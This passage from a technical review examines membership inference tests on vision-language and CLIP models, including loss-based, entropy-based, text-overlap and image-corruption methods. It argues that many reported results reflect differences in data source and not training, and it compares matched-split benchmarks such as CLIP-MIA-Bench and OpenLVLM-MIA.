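When an image is altered, a member's vector can move less than a nonmember's even though its similarity to the caption falls more. *EncoderMI* relies on the first effect, and the altered-image test of Ko and colleagues relies on the second. For vectors of length one, if an image and its altered copy have a cosine similarity of $c$, the similarity to any caption can change by at most $\sqrt{2-2c}$. At $c = 0.9$ this limit is 0.45, so a fall of a few hundredths is well within it. A tester therefore can't assume that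 members are "more robust", because the direction of the effect depends on what the test compares.

### Loss and the least likely tokens

The oldest test for a generative model calculates the loss on the answer and flags the item as a member if the loss is low. Papers on language models usually report the loss as perplexity, $e^{\ell}$, which gives the same ranking. A perplexity of 2 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The tester needs grey-box access and the true text.

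Min-K%, a refinement from research on language models, scores a text using only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. It assumes that an unseen text will contain a few tokens with very low probability, and that training on a text raises most of those probabilities. In one ten-token sentence, for example, the model might give eight tokens a probability of 0.9 and two a probability of 0.05, while in another it gives every token 0.505. Both sentences have a perplexity of about 1.98, so the loss test cannot separate them. Min-20% averages the logarithms of the two lowest probabilities, which gives −3.00 for the first sentence and −0.68 for the second, so the second looks much more like a member.

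*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) evaluates both tests on LLaVA using 600 texts. The members were answers from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, and the non-members were answers GPT-4 wrote to the same questions about the same images. For 64-word answers, the AUC was 0.988 for perplexity and 0.980 for Min-20%. For 32-word answers, the AUCs fell to 0.779 and 0.603, respectively.

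In a test for text from the language model's original training, perplexity had an AUC of only 0.505 on 64-word Wikipedia passages and 0.582 on 256-word passages. It may have done better on LLaVA's instruction data partly because the model trained on that data last. But a text-only GPT-4 wrote the member answers from captions, while a GPT-4 that took images as input wrote the non-member answers, and any resulting difference in style could also have lowered the loss on the members.

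### Why an image has no target text

Neither test works directly on an image. When LLaVA processes a sentence, each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, so the tester can look up the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. An image reaches the language model as a series of vectors from the projector, and these vectors don't match any vocabulary entries. The model still outputs a probability for every vocabulary token at each image position, but none of those tokens is the correct one, so the tester can't compute a loss.

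Li and colleagues avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to score the shape of the probability distribution, which doesn't require knowing the correct token. Probability concentrated on one token, rather than spread over many, indicates confidence. This method works at image positions as well as text positions.

The second option is to have the model generate the missing text. The tester sends the image with an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail" and saves the description it returns. The tester then sends the image, instruction and description back in as one sequence and records the probabilities at every position. These divide into image, instruction and description slices. Since a language model predicts each token from everything before it, the probabilities in the text slices depend on the image too. Perplexity and Min-K% now have target tokens, although the description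 slice measures the model's confidence in its own words rather than its fit to a caption from the training data.

### The MaxRényi-K% score

Li and colleagues measure uncertainty with Rényi entropy. For a distribution $p$ over the vocabulary and an order $\alpha$ other than 1,

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the formula's limit is Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes $-\log \max_j p_j$, which depends only on the likeliest token. MaxRényi-K% is the average entropy over the K% of positions where entropy is highest:

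$$\text{MaxRényi-K\%} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M} H_\alpha\big(p^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of those positions and $p^{(i)}$ is the next-token distribution at position $i$. The assumption is that the model is more confident about images it trained on, so a low value indicates a member. (To fit the convention that members score higher, put a minus sign in front.)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the sequence has four positions. At $\alpha = 2$ the entropy is $-\log(p_1^2 + p_2^2 + p_3^2)$.

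| Position | Probabilities of the three tokens | Sum of squares | Entropy ($\alpha = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.660 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.380 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.340 | 1.08 |

With K = 50, the score is the average of the two highest entropies, 0.97 and 1.08, which is 1.02. With K = 100, it is the average of all four, 0.63. With K = 0, the paper defines it as the single highest value, 1.08. The prediction at position 1 is almost certain and would be for nearly any image, so leaving such positions out may help.

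The order $\alpha$ controls how much the unlikely tokens count. For position 2, the entropy is 0.85 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.64 at 1, 0.42 at 2 and 0.22 at $\infty$. At low orders, the entropy is more sensitive to small differences among the unlikely tokens, and Li and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the best results overall.

They also built the VL-MIA test sets. On VL-MIA/Flickr, the highest AUC for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.743, at $\alpha = 1$ and K = 10, using the instruction and description slices together. On the description slice, perplexity reached 0.667 and Min-20% reached 0.670. The non-members in VL-MIA/DALL-E are pictures that the image generator DALL-E 2 made from captions of the members. AUCs on this set were generally closer to 0.5.

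Some of the advantage over the older tests may be due to chance. Li and colleagues tried 48 combinations for LLaVA alone, from four orders, three values of K and four choices of slice. With 300 members and 300 non-members, an AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.02, so the highest of 48 estimates is probably too high. An auditor with one scan and no labelled items would also have to choose a combination in advance. The choice matters, because on the instruction slice the AUC for perplexity was 0.378, meaning that members usually had *higher* perplexity than non-members. Li and colleagues suggest that after the word "Describe" the model is more likely to start describing a familiar image than to predict the rest of the instruction.

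They also applied the score to GPT-4 through its commercial API, on 200 images from each set. The API returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so they assumed a vocabulary of 32,000 and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 31,995. The highest AUC was 0.630 on the Flickr images and 0.815 on the DALL-E images, and they present the DALL-E result as evidence that closed models leak. Yet they also write that this version of GPT-4 "likely does not see the member data in either dataset". If that is true, neither set contained members, and 0.815 measures how differently GPT-4 responds to web images and DALL-E's pictures. Even if the sentence is a mistake and they meant the opposite, the membership labels for GPT-4 are guesses.

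### Comparing the output with the true text

A tester who gets only text from a model, but has the image's true caption, can ask the model to describe the image and measure how similar the description is to the caption. This test assumes that a model tends to reproduce wording from its training data. M4I (2022) used it on a small image-captioning network of an older design, measuring similarity with ROUGE and BLEU, which were developed for grading summaries and translations.

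ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams (pairs of adjacent words). If the radiologist wrote "small nodule in the left lower lobe" and the model produces "a nodule in the left lung", the report has six bigrams and the output has five. They share "nodule in", "in the" and "the left". ROUGE-2 recall is 3/6 = 0.50, precision is 3/5 = 0.60, and their harmonic mean, the usual summary figure, is 0.55. BLEU is based on precision. It normally combines the matches for runs of one to four words and lowers the score if the output is too short. Neither measure counts synonyms as matches, so "a small mass at the base of the left lung" would have a low ROUGE-2 score although it describes much the same finding.

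In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE-2, which doesn't count synonyms as matches, with embedding similarity, which converts both texts into vectors and compares their meaning. ROUGE-2 worked better in most of their tests. They explain that a good model gets the meaning right for members and non-members alike, but that training on an example affects which of two suitable words the model chooses.

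They also tried the methods from M4I on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, another generative vision-language model. The method based on text overlap worked, though less well than their own test. M4I's other method, which compares the image with the generated text, failed completely. Modern models accurately describe even images they weren't trained on, so a good match between image and text no longer indicates membership.

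### From one item to a set

Hu and colleagues first tested single items. They trained a LLaVA model, asked it the questions from 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members of the instruction-tuning data, and measured the embedding similarity between its answers and the true ones. The AUC was 0.5673. They judged this too weak to use, so they tested a set of items at once and varied the temperature.

Averaging over a set works because the luck in individual scores partly cancels out. Suppose the answers for known non-members have an average similarity of 0.55 to the true answers, the hospital's items average 0.62, and both have a standard deviation of 0.10. For one item of each kind, the difference of 0.07 is half its standard error and means nothing. For 25 items of each kind the standard error is

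$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{25} + \frac{0.10^2}{25}} = 0.028$$

and the difference is about 2.5 times as large. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the expected direction less than 1% of the time.

A generative model uses temperature much as CLIP's loss does, dividing its raw scores for the next token by $T$ before converting them into probabilities. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high one the choice is more random. Hu and colleagues reason that the correct answer for a member starts with a large lead over the alternatives, so raising the temperature can shrink that lead more. In their illustration, a higher temperature cuts the correct token's lead from 0.93 to 0.17 for a member, but only from 0.29 to 0.13 for a non-member.

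The test has four versions, each designed for testers with less information than the one before. All four use only the generated text, but the first and third also require a service that lets users set the temperature.

| Version | What the tester needs besides the set of images | How it scores the set |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | True answers, and a dataset from the same source as the training data | Trains a similar model with known members, then a classifier on how answer similarity changes across temperatures |
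| Reference | True answers, and a set of known members or non-members | Checks whether average similarity differs between the two sets |
| Target-only | True answers | Compares similarity at a low and a high temperature, such as 0.1 and 1.6 |
| Image-only | Nothing | Asks for 10 descriptions of each image and measures how much they agree |

On LLaVA, the shadow-model version was over 80% accurate for sets of five items and about 90% accurate for sets of ten, though the abstract calls the figure for five an AUC. These results are for questions that require reasoning about an image, the easiest kind to test. For sets of 20, the reference version with known non-members and ROUGE-2 had an AUC of 0.93 on reasoning questions. Its AUC was 0.72 on detailed descriptions, because any good model produces something close to the true text. Results were also worse for longer answers, because a single word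 that differs from the true text affects everything the model writes after it.

Much of this success comes from averaging over many items, each of which carries a very weak signal. If single items have an AUC of 0.5673, and their scores are independent and normally distributed, the gap $d$ grows with the square root of the set's size. Averages over 20 items should then have an AUC of about 0.78, and averages over 100 items about 0.95. The published AUCs for the reference version, using the same embedding similarity, are 0.68 to 0.81 for 20 items and 0.86 to 0.98 for 100.

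A difference in source is a much less likely explanation for these results than for most others in this section, because Hu and colleagues trained the models themselves and took members and non-members from the same instruction-tuning datasets. But the results cover only instruction tuning, the last stage of training, and not web-scale pretraining. The 1,000 test sets are also not fully independent, because the team drew them from the same pool and many must share items.

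By testing a set, the hospital would learn whether the developers had trained on a batch of its scans as a whole, which is useful if it suspects that someone handed over an archive. A patient with several years of X-rays could do the same on a smaller scale. The test is less useful if only some of the items were in the training data. Hu and colleagues found that it remained reasonably reliable as long as fewer than 20% of the items in a set differed from the rest in membership status, and became less reliable beyond that.

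### Blurred images and perturbed neighbours

Another group of tests alters the item and measures how much the model's response changes. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted the idea of *EncoderMI* to LLaVA-1.5. They assume that a model trained on an image will still represent it well when some detail is missing.

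In the version for open models, the tester blurs the image slightly, passes the original and the blurred copy through the vision encoder and projector, and averages the cosine similarity of corresponding patches. On VL-MIA/Flickr, this test had an AUC of 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and found 33% of members at an FPR of 5%. For closed models, the tester asks for short descriptions of the original and of a heavily blurred copy, then compares the two texts by embedding similarity. The AUC fell to 0.652 and the share of members found fell to 14%.

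Wu and colleagues then ran the test on the CLIP vision encoder alone and got an AUC of 0.885, slightly higher than before. LLaVA-1.5's developers had kept that encoder frozen throughout training, so its output for an image is the same whether or not they trained on the image. The test therefore cannot have detected LLaVA's own training data. Wu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's original training data may have included the member images. This is possible, but the two groups of photographs may also just differ in how much a blur changes them, which depends on the image as well as on the training. Wu and colleagues report that their test fails on VL-MIA/DALL-E because many DALL-E 2 images withstand corruption better than the photographs they imitate, whether or not those photographs were members.

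A tester with grey-box access can compare losses instead of vectors or texts. FiMMIA (2025) makes slightly altered versions of an item, known as neighbours, and measures how much the loss changes from the item to each neighbour. A small neural network, trained on items of known membership, converts these changes into a score. The method assumes that training lowers the loss on the exact item more than on its neighbours. An item that would have a low loss under any model should have low-loss neighbours too, so the comparison removes part of what makes a plain loss threshold unreliable. But the tester has to supply reference data, and the network can learn any other difference between the members and non-members in it.

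Li and colleagues had tried a simpler test, which compared the token probabilities for an image with those for an altered copy. On LLaVA and VL-MIA/Flickr, its AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, depending on the slice.

### Questions that only memory could answer

In November 2025, *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* introduced a test that asks the model about hidden details of a single image. The test assumes that a confident description proves little, because a model can describe a sunrise over the sea without having trained on that photograph. But if a covered object on a table might equally well be a cup, a plate or a bowl, judging by its surroundings, a model that reliably picks the right one may have learned it from the original image.

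The procedure has four steps.

1. Image-segmentation software finds the main objects in the picture.
2. The tester covers an object with a black patch, and a commercial model lists other objects that would fit there. A second kind of question shows the picture in grey with a box around an object and offers several plausible colours.
3. A language model that receives only a written description of the covered image rates how plausible the alternatives are. The tester drops questions that general knowledge could settle, and favours objects closely related to the image's description, since training is more likely to have dealt with those.
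4. The target model answers the remaining questions. Unusually confident correct answers indicate a member.

The third step addresses a problem with all the output-based tests, that a capable model can give the same answer as a model that trained on the item, even if it never saw the item itself. The procedure still assumes that the model retained details that training may not have required it to learn. LLaVA's loss counts only the answer tokens, so if no training text mentioned the cup, the model could have retained it only through the gradients from other words. The colour questions would be useless for the hospital, because X-rays and CT scans are already grey.

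Across four models and three datasets, the paper reports results comparable to those of grey-box and white-box tests. One of the datasets, built around a public model called DAM, takes members and non-members from the same distribution, which makes it a fairer evaluation than the VL-MIA sets. The paper calls its test the first black-box one for these models and lists the work of Hu and colleagues among methods that need internal probabilities, but all four versions of Hu and colleagues' method use only generated text.

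Two papers from 2026, *DistractMIA* and one on cross-modal semantic alignment, also test single images without access to probabilities or weights. The alignment paper's AUC of 0.8211 for LLaVA-1.5 is far above the 0.652 that Wu and colleagues obtained from output text on the same kind of Flickr images. The newer score may capture much more evidence of training in the output, or it may just be more sensitive to the difference in upload dates between members and non-members.

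## How much of their success comes from differences between the datasets?

A distribution shift is a difference between the member and non-member sets that is unrelated to training. Most published tests of vision-language models used sets with such a difference. In VL-MIA/Flickr, the members are photographs from COCO, a research collection gathered from Flickr before 2014, and the non-members are photographs uploaded after 1 January 2024. In VL-MIA/DALL-E, the members are images from the web and the non-members are synthetic. For contrastive models, Ko and colleagues took members from LAION and non-members from CC12M, CC3M and COCO. A test can do well on any of these by telling the two collections apart.

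Suppose a test's scores follow normal curves of equal spread. Write $d_{\text{train}}$ for the number of standard deviations by which training raises a member's score, and $d_{\text{source}}$ for the gap there would be between the two collections if the model had trained on neither. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{train}} + d_{\text{source}}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $d_{\text{train}} = 0.05$ and $d_{\text{source}} = 1.5$, the AUC is 0.864. If the model had never trained on the "members", it would still be 0.856. With no difference in source, it would be 0.514. A difference in source can also lower the AUC. If $d_{\text{source}}$ is −0.5, the AUC is 0.375, and the members appear to be the unfamiliar items.

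The same problem affects a tester's threshold. If the hospital sets its threshold on this year's scans, but scans from its old machine score higher on any model, the test will flag the old scans whether or not anyone trained on them. Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that such a mismatch produces both false positives and false negatives.

### Guessing membership without the model

A model-free baseline is a classifier that predicts membership from the data alone. If the members and non-members come from the same source, the baseline's AUC should be about 0.5.

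Gomez built a classifier for the comparison that Ko and colleagues had used, LAION against the three other collections. It counts the words in each caption and ignores the images. He trained it on 80% of the labelled pairs and tested it on the rest. It reached an AUC of 0.984 and found 96% of members at an FPR of 1%. The best test by Ko and colleagues, which did query the model, had reached 0.941 and 76%. Real testers could not use this classifier, because training it requires many known members, but it measures how different the collections are.

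The source is just as easy to identify from images. Zhu and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a small image-classification network, on 300 images from VL-MIA/Flickr and tested it on the other 300, where it reached an AUC of 0.991. MaxRényi-K%, the best of the membership tests they ran on LLaVA-1.5 with the same dataset, reached 0.666.

The COCO images and the recent images in VL-MIA/Flickr differ partly in what they show. Zhu and colleagues ran an object detector with 1,203 categories over the images and gave a classifier only the object counts, which was enough for an AUC of 0.820. The COCO images contained more wildlife, such as giraffes, and the recent ones contained more man-made things, such as ships.

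On VL-MIA/DALL-E the same classifier reached an AUC of only 0.532, because each synthetic image shows much the same objects as the member image whose caption produced it. The synthetic images differ from the members in texture. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of brightness, from broad gradients to fine grain. They sorted the waves into ten bands by fineness and averaged the strength of the waves in each band. A linear classifier using only these ten averages per image reached an AUC of 0.996.

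Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, ran similar checks on more datasets. For images, they trained a shallow classifier on traditional features such as colour histograms and local texture patterns, and compared its result with the best test result they could find in the literature.

| Dataset | Best published test (AUC) | Model-free baseline (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| VL-MIA/Flickr | 0.942 | 0.991 |
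| VL-MIA/Flickr, 2,000-image version | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| VL-MIA/DALL-E | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| VL-MIA/Text, 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA/Text, 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |

The baseline easily outperforms the published tests on the three image sets, but the published tests do better on the two text sets. Their lead on text could still come from differences between the collections, because a baseline's AUC is only a lower bound on how separable the collections are. On VL-MIA/DALL-E, for example, MaxRényi-K% scored 0.949 against Cambrian-1, another generative vision-language model, while EfficientNet scored 0.874. But the ten texture numbers separate the images better than either, so the test's lead over EfficientNet is not evidence that it detected anything beyond the difference in source.

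*VidLeaks* (2026), a study of text-to-video models, mistakenly treats the AUC of its model-free classifier as an upper bound on what the data alone could reveal. The classifier scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on three models, and the paper's membership test scored higher on all three, up to 0.98. A better argument in the paper is that the test did worst on the model whose data had the largest difference in source, which would be unexpected if the test merely detected that difference. This is some evidence of a real membership signal, but it comes from only three models, and the test may respond to a different feature of the videos from the one the classifier found.

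### A dataset that passes one check and fails another

Emelyanov and colleagues found only one image dataset that was mostly unaffected, LAION-MI, which other researchers built for testing image generators. Its members come from the LAION data used to train Stable Diffusion, and its non-members from a later web crawl. The baseline found 1.11% of members at an FPR of 1%, almost exactly what guessing would achieve. (The best published test found 2.42%.)

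That baseline looked at images, however, and LAION-MI consists of image-caption pairs, which can differ between members and non-members even if the images look alike. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its caption. Members matched better, with an average similarity of 0.270 compared with 0.241 for non-members, and using this similarity alone as a membership score gave an AUC of 0.668.

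The paper then kept 6,400 of the 9,578 non-members, chosen so that their similarities matched those of the members. The AUC of CLIP similarity fell to 0.503, and the AUC of a membership test called SD-MIA fell from 0.611 to 0.571. SD-MIA's AUC against the 3,178 discarded non-members was 0.691. Its AUC against all the non-members is the average of the other two, weighted by group size, so about a third of the test's margin over chance came from the badly matched captions. The remaining 0.071 may come from membership or from a difference that nobody has matched yet.

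Comparing scans is therefore not enough for the hospital. If its member reports are detailed and its non-member reports are two lines long, a test on scan-report pairs could succeed because of that difference, even if all the scans came from one machine in one month.

Researchers have kept using the old datasets. *AutoMIA* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for better membership scores, and *DistractMIA* both evaluate on the original VL-MIA splits. *DistractMIA* describes the DALL-E set as more challenging because its paired images reduce the effect of dates. The pairing does reduce that effect, but texture still distinguishes the images in each pair. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) introduces a new dataset with the old design, in which members come from LAION and non-members are Flickr photographs from 2025 onwards.

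### Images that share one membership status

A classifier trained to identify an image's source will find differences between the datasets if there are any. The membership tests were not trained on source labels, so the classifier's success doesn't prove that they use the same differences. Zhu and colleagues tested this directly by rearranging the VL-MIA images into two new sets.

One set contains only images the models had trained on, with COCO photographs labelled "members" and LAION images labelled "non-members". The other contains only images the models had not trained on, with recent Flickr photographs labelled "members" and DALL-E images labelled "non-members". A test that detects only training should have an AUC of about 0.5 on both sets. The table compares the AUCs of MaxRényi-K% on LLaVA-1.5, calculated on the instruction slice, with those of EfficientNet.

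| "Members" against "non-members" | True status | MaxRényi-K% | Images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO against recent Flickr | Differs | 0.666 | 0.991 |
| LAION against DALL-E | Differs | 0.718 | 0.874 |
| COCO against LAION | All members | 0.848 | 0.973 |
| Recent Flickr against DALL-E | All non-members | 0.799 | 0.996 |

The test did better when the images did not differ in membership. Some other tests separated the images almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. For example, on Cambrian-1 and the all-member set, a score based on the gap between the most likely and second most likely tokens had an AUC of 0.017.

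The all-member result may reflect how often the models trained on each image rather than differences between the datasets. Developers use COCO in several of their datasets, so the models may have trained on its photographs more often than on the LAION images, and a test that detected the extra exposure would be working correctly. Extra exposure can't explain the all-non-member result, which is therefore more convincing evidence that the tests detect dataset differences.

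The experiment shows that the tests respond strongly to the source of an image. It doesn't measure how much of the original 0.666 came from source, because comparing COCO with LAION is different from comparing COCO with recent Flickr images. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for text-only language models, uses a design that could answer this. It pairs one set of non-members with two alternative sets of members, one matched to the non-members in text quality, date and vocabulary, and the other matched only in the number of texts and tokens. Since the non-members stay the same, a change in a test's AUC between the two versions is due to the choice of members.

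### Measuring how far apart two sets are

Before running a membership test, researchers can measure how much the member and non-member sets differ. They use four measures for vision-language data.

A **classifier two-sample test** turns the model-free baseline into a formal procedure. The researcher trains a classifier to tell the sets apart, scores it on items it did not train on, and checks how often shuffled labels give an equally good result. Miyamoto and colleagues used logistic regression on vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and shuffled the labels 1,000 times.

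**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This measure needs no classifier. It compares the average closeness of two items from the same set with the average closeness of two items from different sets:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are members' vectors, $y$ and $y'$ are non-members' vectors, and $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If $k$ averages 0.40 for pairs within each set and 0.38 for mixed pairs, MMD² is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.04. If the two sets follow the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero, apart from sampling error. The constant $\gamma$ sets what counts as distant, and Miyamoto and colleagues derived it from the median distance between items.

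**Fréchet distance.** This approximates each set of vectors by a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how the vectors spread in every direction) and measures the distance between the two distributions:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1-2(\Sigma_0\Sigma_1)^{1/2}\right)$$

With only one dimension this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

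Miyamoto and colleagues applied these three measures to the VL-MIA sets and to their own benchmark, OpenLVLM-MIA, which has separate sets for three stages of training.

| Dataset | Two-sample test (AUC) | MMD | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-MIA/Flickr | 0.949 | 0.0188 | 0.428 |
| VL-MIA/DALL-E | 0.729 | 0.0061 | 0.157 |
| OpenLVLM-MIA, vision encoder | 0.554 | 0.0018 | 0.142 |
| OpenLVLM-MIA, projector | 0.583 | 0.0022 | 0.152 |
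| OpenLVLM-MIA, instruction tuning | 0.515 | 0.0016 | 0.137 |

All three measures detect the difference between members and non-members in VL-MIA/Flickr, but they greatly understate it in VL-MIA/DALL-E. The Fréchet distance for VL-MIA/DALL-E is barely above that of the projector set, yet ten numbers describing texture separate its members from its non-members almost perfectly. DINOv2's vectors probably record what an image shows more faithfully than its texture, and any measure calculated from vectors will miss whatever the encoder discarded. Small samples also make the Fréchet distance harder to interpret. A few hundred images are too few to estimate a large covariance matrix well, so the estimated distance is above zero even for two random halves of one collection.

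Zhu and colleagues designed **WiRED** (Wasserstein Ratio of Embedded Representations) to address both problems. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For two equal-sized sets of single numbers, this is the average gap between corresponding numbers after both sets are sorted. For example, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 6} have gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 1.33. The exact calculation is slow for long vectors, so the sliced Wasserstein distance (SWD) projects the vectors onto many random lines, calculates the distance along each line and averages the results.

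A distance of 1.33 means little without something to compare it with. WiRED divides the distance between the two sets by the distance between two random parts of the same set:

$$\text{WiRED}_i = \frac{\text{SWD}(S_{11}, S_2')}{\text{SWD}(S_{11}, S_{12})}, \qquad \text{WiRED} = \max_i \text{WiRED}_i$$

$S_{11}$ and $S_{12}$ are separate random samples of the first set, and $S_2'$ is a sample of the second set of the same size. The index $i$ runs over different ways of converting images into vectors. Zhu and colleagues used two, EfficientNet's features for content and the band strengths for texture, and the maximum selects the one that shows the larger difference. A ratio near 1 means that the second set is about as far from the first as two samples of the first are from each other.

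WiRED was 2.10 for VL-MIA/Flickr and 3.00 for VL-MIA/DALL-E, so it detected the texture difference that DINOv2 largely missed. For the rearranged sets it was 2.42 (all members) and 6.60 (all non-members). The calculation takes about ten seconds for 600 images, but WiRED values are comparable only between samples of the same size. As samples grow, the distance between two random parts of one set shrinks towards zero, while the distance between two truly different sets does not, so the same difference in source gives a higher ratio.

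### CLIP-MIA-Bench

The surest way to avoid differences between the datasets is to draw members and non-members at random from one source and process them identically, which is called a matched split. For a large model, someone has to set the non-members aside before training starts.

Gomez did this for CLIP. He started from CommonPool, a public list of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the web, and downloaded roughly 80% of them. He shrank large images, blurred faces and kept the 40% of pairs whose image and caption matched best. The data came in files of up to 10,000 pairs, and because CommonPool's makers had shuffled the list, each file was a random sample of the whole. Gomez held out 26 files as non-members, trained on 40,000 others, and picked 26 of those as members. His evaluation set has 27,000 member pairs and 27,000 non-member pairs. He trained the largest of his three models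 on 400 million pairs, as many as OpenAI used for CLIP, and the two models have the same average accuracy on 38 standard tasks (56.3%).

The following table compares results on this benchmark with results on the mixed sources that Ko and colleagues used. The models have the same architecture and were each trained on about 400 million pairs.

| Test | AUC, mixed sources | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC, matched split | TPR at 1% FPR |
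|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption words only (no model) | 0.984 | 96% | 0.501 | 0.98% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.759 | 7.6% | 0.511 | 1.07% |
| With altered images | 0.790 | 9.2% | 0.513 | 1.00% |
| Weakly supervised | 0.935 | 74% | 0.501 | 0.88% |
| Average similarity with dropout | 0.983 | 90% | 0.526 | 0.60% |

Of the three tests by Ko and colleagues, the weakly supervised one has the largest drop in performance on the matched split. It had found three quarters of the members at an FPR of 1%, but on this split it finds fewer than guessing would. This confirms the suspicion that its classifier had learned what LAION pairs look like. Averaging over runs with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) is a standard way to recognise data unlike the training data. Gomez included it for that reason, and with mixed sources it beat every other test that queried the model.

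Copied images could hide a real signal in the matched split. Images are often reposted on the web, so some held-out pairs may have had copies among the training files. If a share $\rho$ of the non-members are really members, and the test's true AUC is $A$, the measured AUC is $(1-\rho)A + 0.5\rho$. With 10% copies, a true AUC of 0.60 would be measured as 0.59. Copies would have to make up most of the held-out set to lower a strong test's AUC to 0.51.

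### Matched splits for generative models

Training a generative model from scratch for this purpose is expensive, and developers seldom set aside any data. Zhu and colleagues instead looked for datasets that were already randomly split into training and test portions, and that developers had used for both training and testing. COCO qualified for all four model families they studied (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision, Cambrian-1 and Molmo). They added three sets of questions about charts and documents for LLaVA-OneVision, and three sets of charts, diagrams and tables for Molmo. They took 300 images from each portion.

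On COCO, the image-only baseline fell from 0.991 to 0.490, and WiRED was 0.97. The membership tests scored between 0.455 and 0.568 across the four models. MaxRényi-K% on LLaVA-OneVision, which had reached 0.955 on VL-MIA/Flickr, scored at most 0.568. On the other six sets, most results were between 0.45 and 0.58.

With only 300 images on each side, these experiments cannot distinguish a true AUC of 0.53 from chance. All but a few of the COCO results are slightly above 0.5, which could come from a very weak signal or, if every test and model used the same 600 images, from one lucky draw.

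Some of the chart and document sets are also imperfectly matched. The baseline reached 0.55 to 0.58 on all three of LLaVA-OneVision's sets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to their removal of repeated images, which may have left members and non-members slightly unbalanced. InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, had the highest WiRED (1.25). Classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors also did best on InfoVQA, and the imbalance may partly explain that result.

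The COCO split also can't test what LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder learned, because the split's non-members may have been in the encoder's undisclosed training data. The split is random, so members and non-members are equally likely to have been in that data, and the comparison between them isn't biased.

### OpenLVLM-MIA and its remaining shift

Miyamoto and colleagues built their benchmark around a model with public training data, so the benchmark can also cover the encoder. It contains 6,000 images, with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of the three training stages.

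For instruction tuning, the non-members come from the validation portion of the same dataset. The other two stages had no held-out portion, so the team took non-members from COYO-700M, another collection of web images from about the same period. These members and non-members are much more alike than COCO and recent Flickr images, but the two-sample test still found a statistically significant difference in both stages (AUCs of 0.554 and 0.583). It found none for instruction tuning.

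The ten membership tests, each run on several slices of the model's output, had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527. The paper describes these results as indistinguishable from random guessing, which is fair for instruction tuning, where AUCs run from 0.484 to 0.527, but not for the projector stage. With 1,000 images on each side, the AUC of a test that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.013, so 0.407 is seven standard errors below chance. The test that produced it, Min-K% on the instruction slice, separated the two sets of images quite reliably but ranked the COYO images as the members.

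The projector stage also has the largest measured difference in source, so the most likely explanation is that COYO images score higher on this test for reasons unrelated to membership. Under the normal-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.407 corresponds to a gap of a third of a standard deviation. A true membership signal worth an AUC of 0.55 on its own would be about half that size, so the difference in source would have hidden it. The low scores in this stage are therefore weak evidence that training on the projector leaves no trace.

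### Was every rival test at chance?

Gomez states that on his matched split, every test except his own loss-and-gradient test had a 95% interval that included 0.5. The dropout test's AUC of 0.526 looks too high for its interval to include 0.5 at the stated sample size, and his comparison of that test with his own confirms the doubt.

He reports that his test beat dropout by a statistically significant amount ($p = 0.00013$), although the two AUCs differ by only 0.0085. The difference can't be significant if dropout's interval extends down to 0.5. Dropout's standard error would then be at least 0.0134, compared with about 0.003 for his own test, whose margin is ±0.006. The difference between the two AUCs would therefore have a standard error of at least 0.010, which is too large for a gap of 0.0085 to be significant.

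A margin of ±0.006 would also put cosine similarity (0.511) and its altered-image version (0.513) above chance. Only the weakly supervised test and the caption baseline are clearly at 0.5. This reading fits the rest of the paper better than the claim it replaces, because Gomez later measures how the similarity gap shrinks as the training set grows, which requires a nonzero gap. The split was random, so the small excess over chance most likely comes from training. It is of very little use, since the two histograms still share about 96% of their area at an AUC of 0.526.

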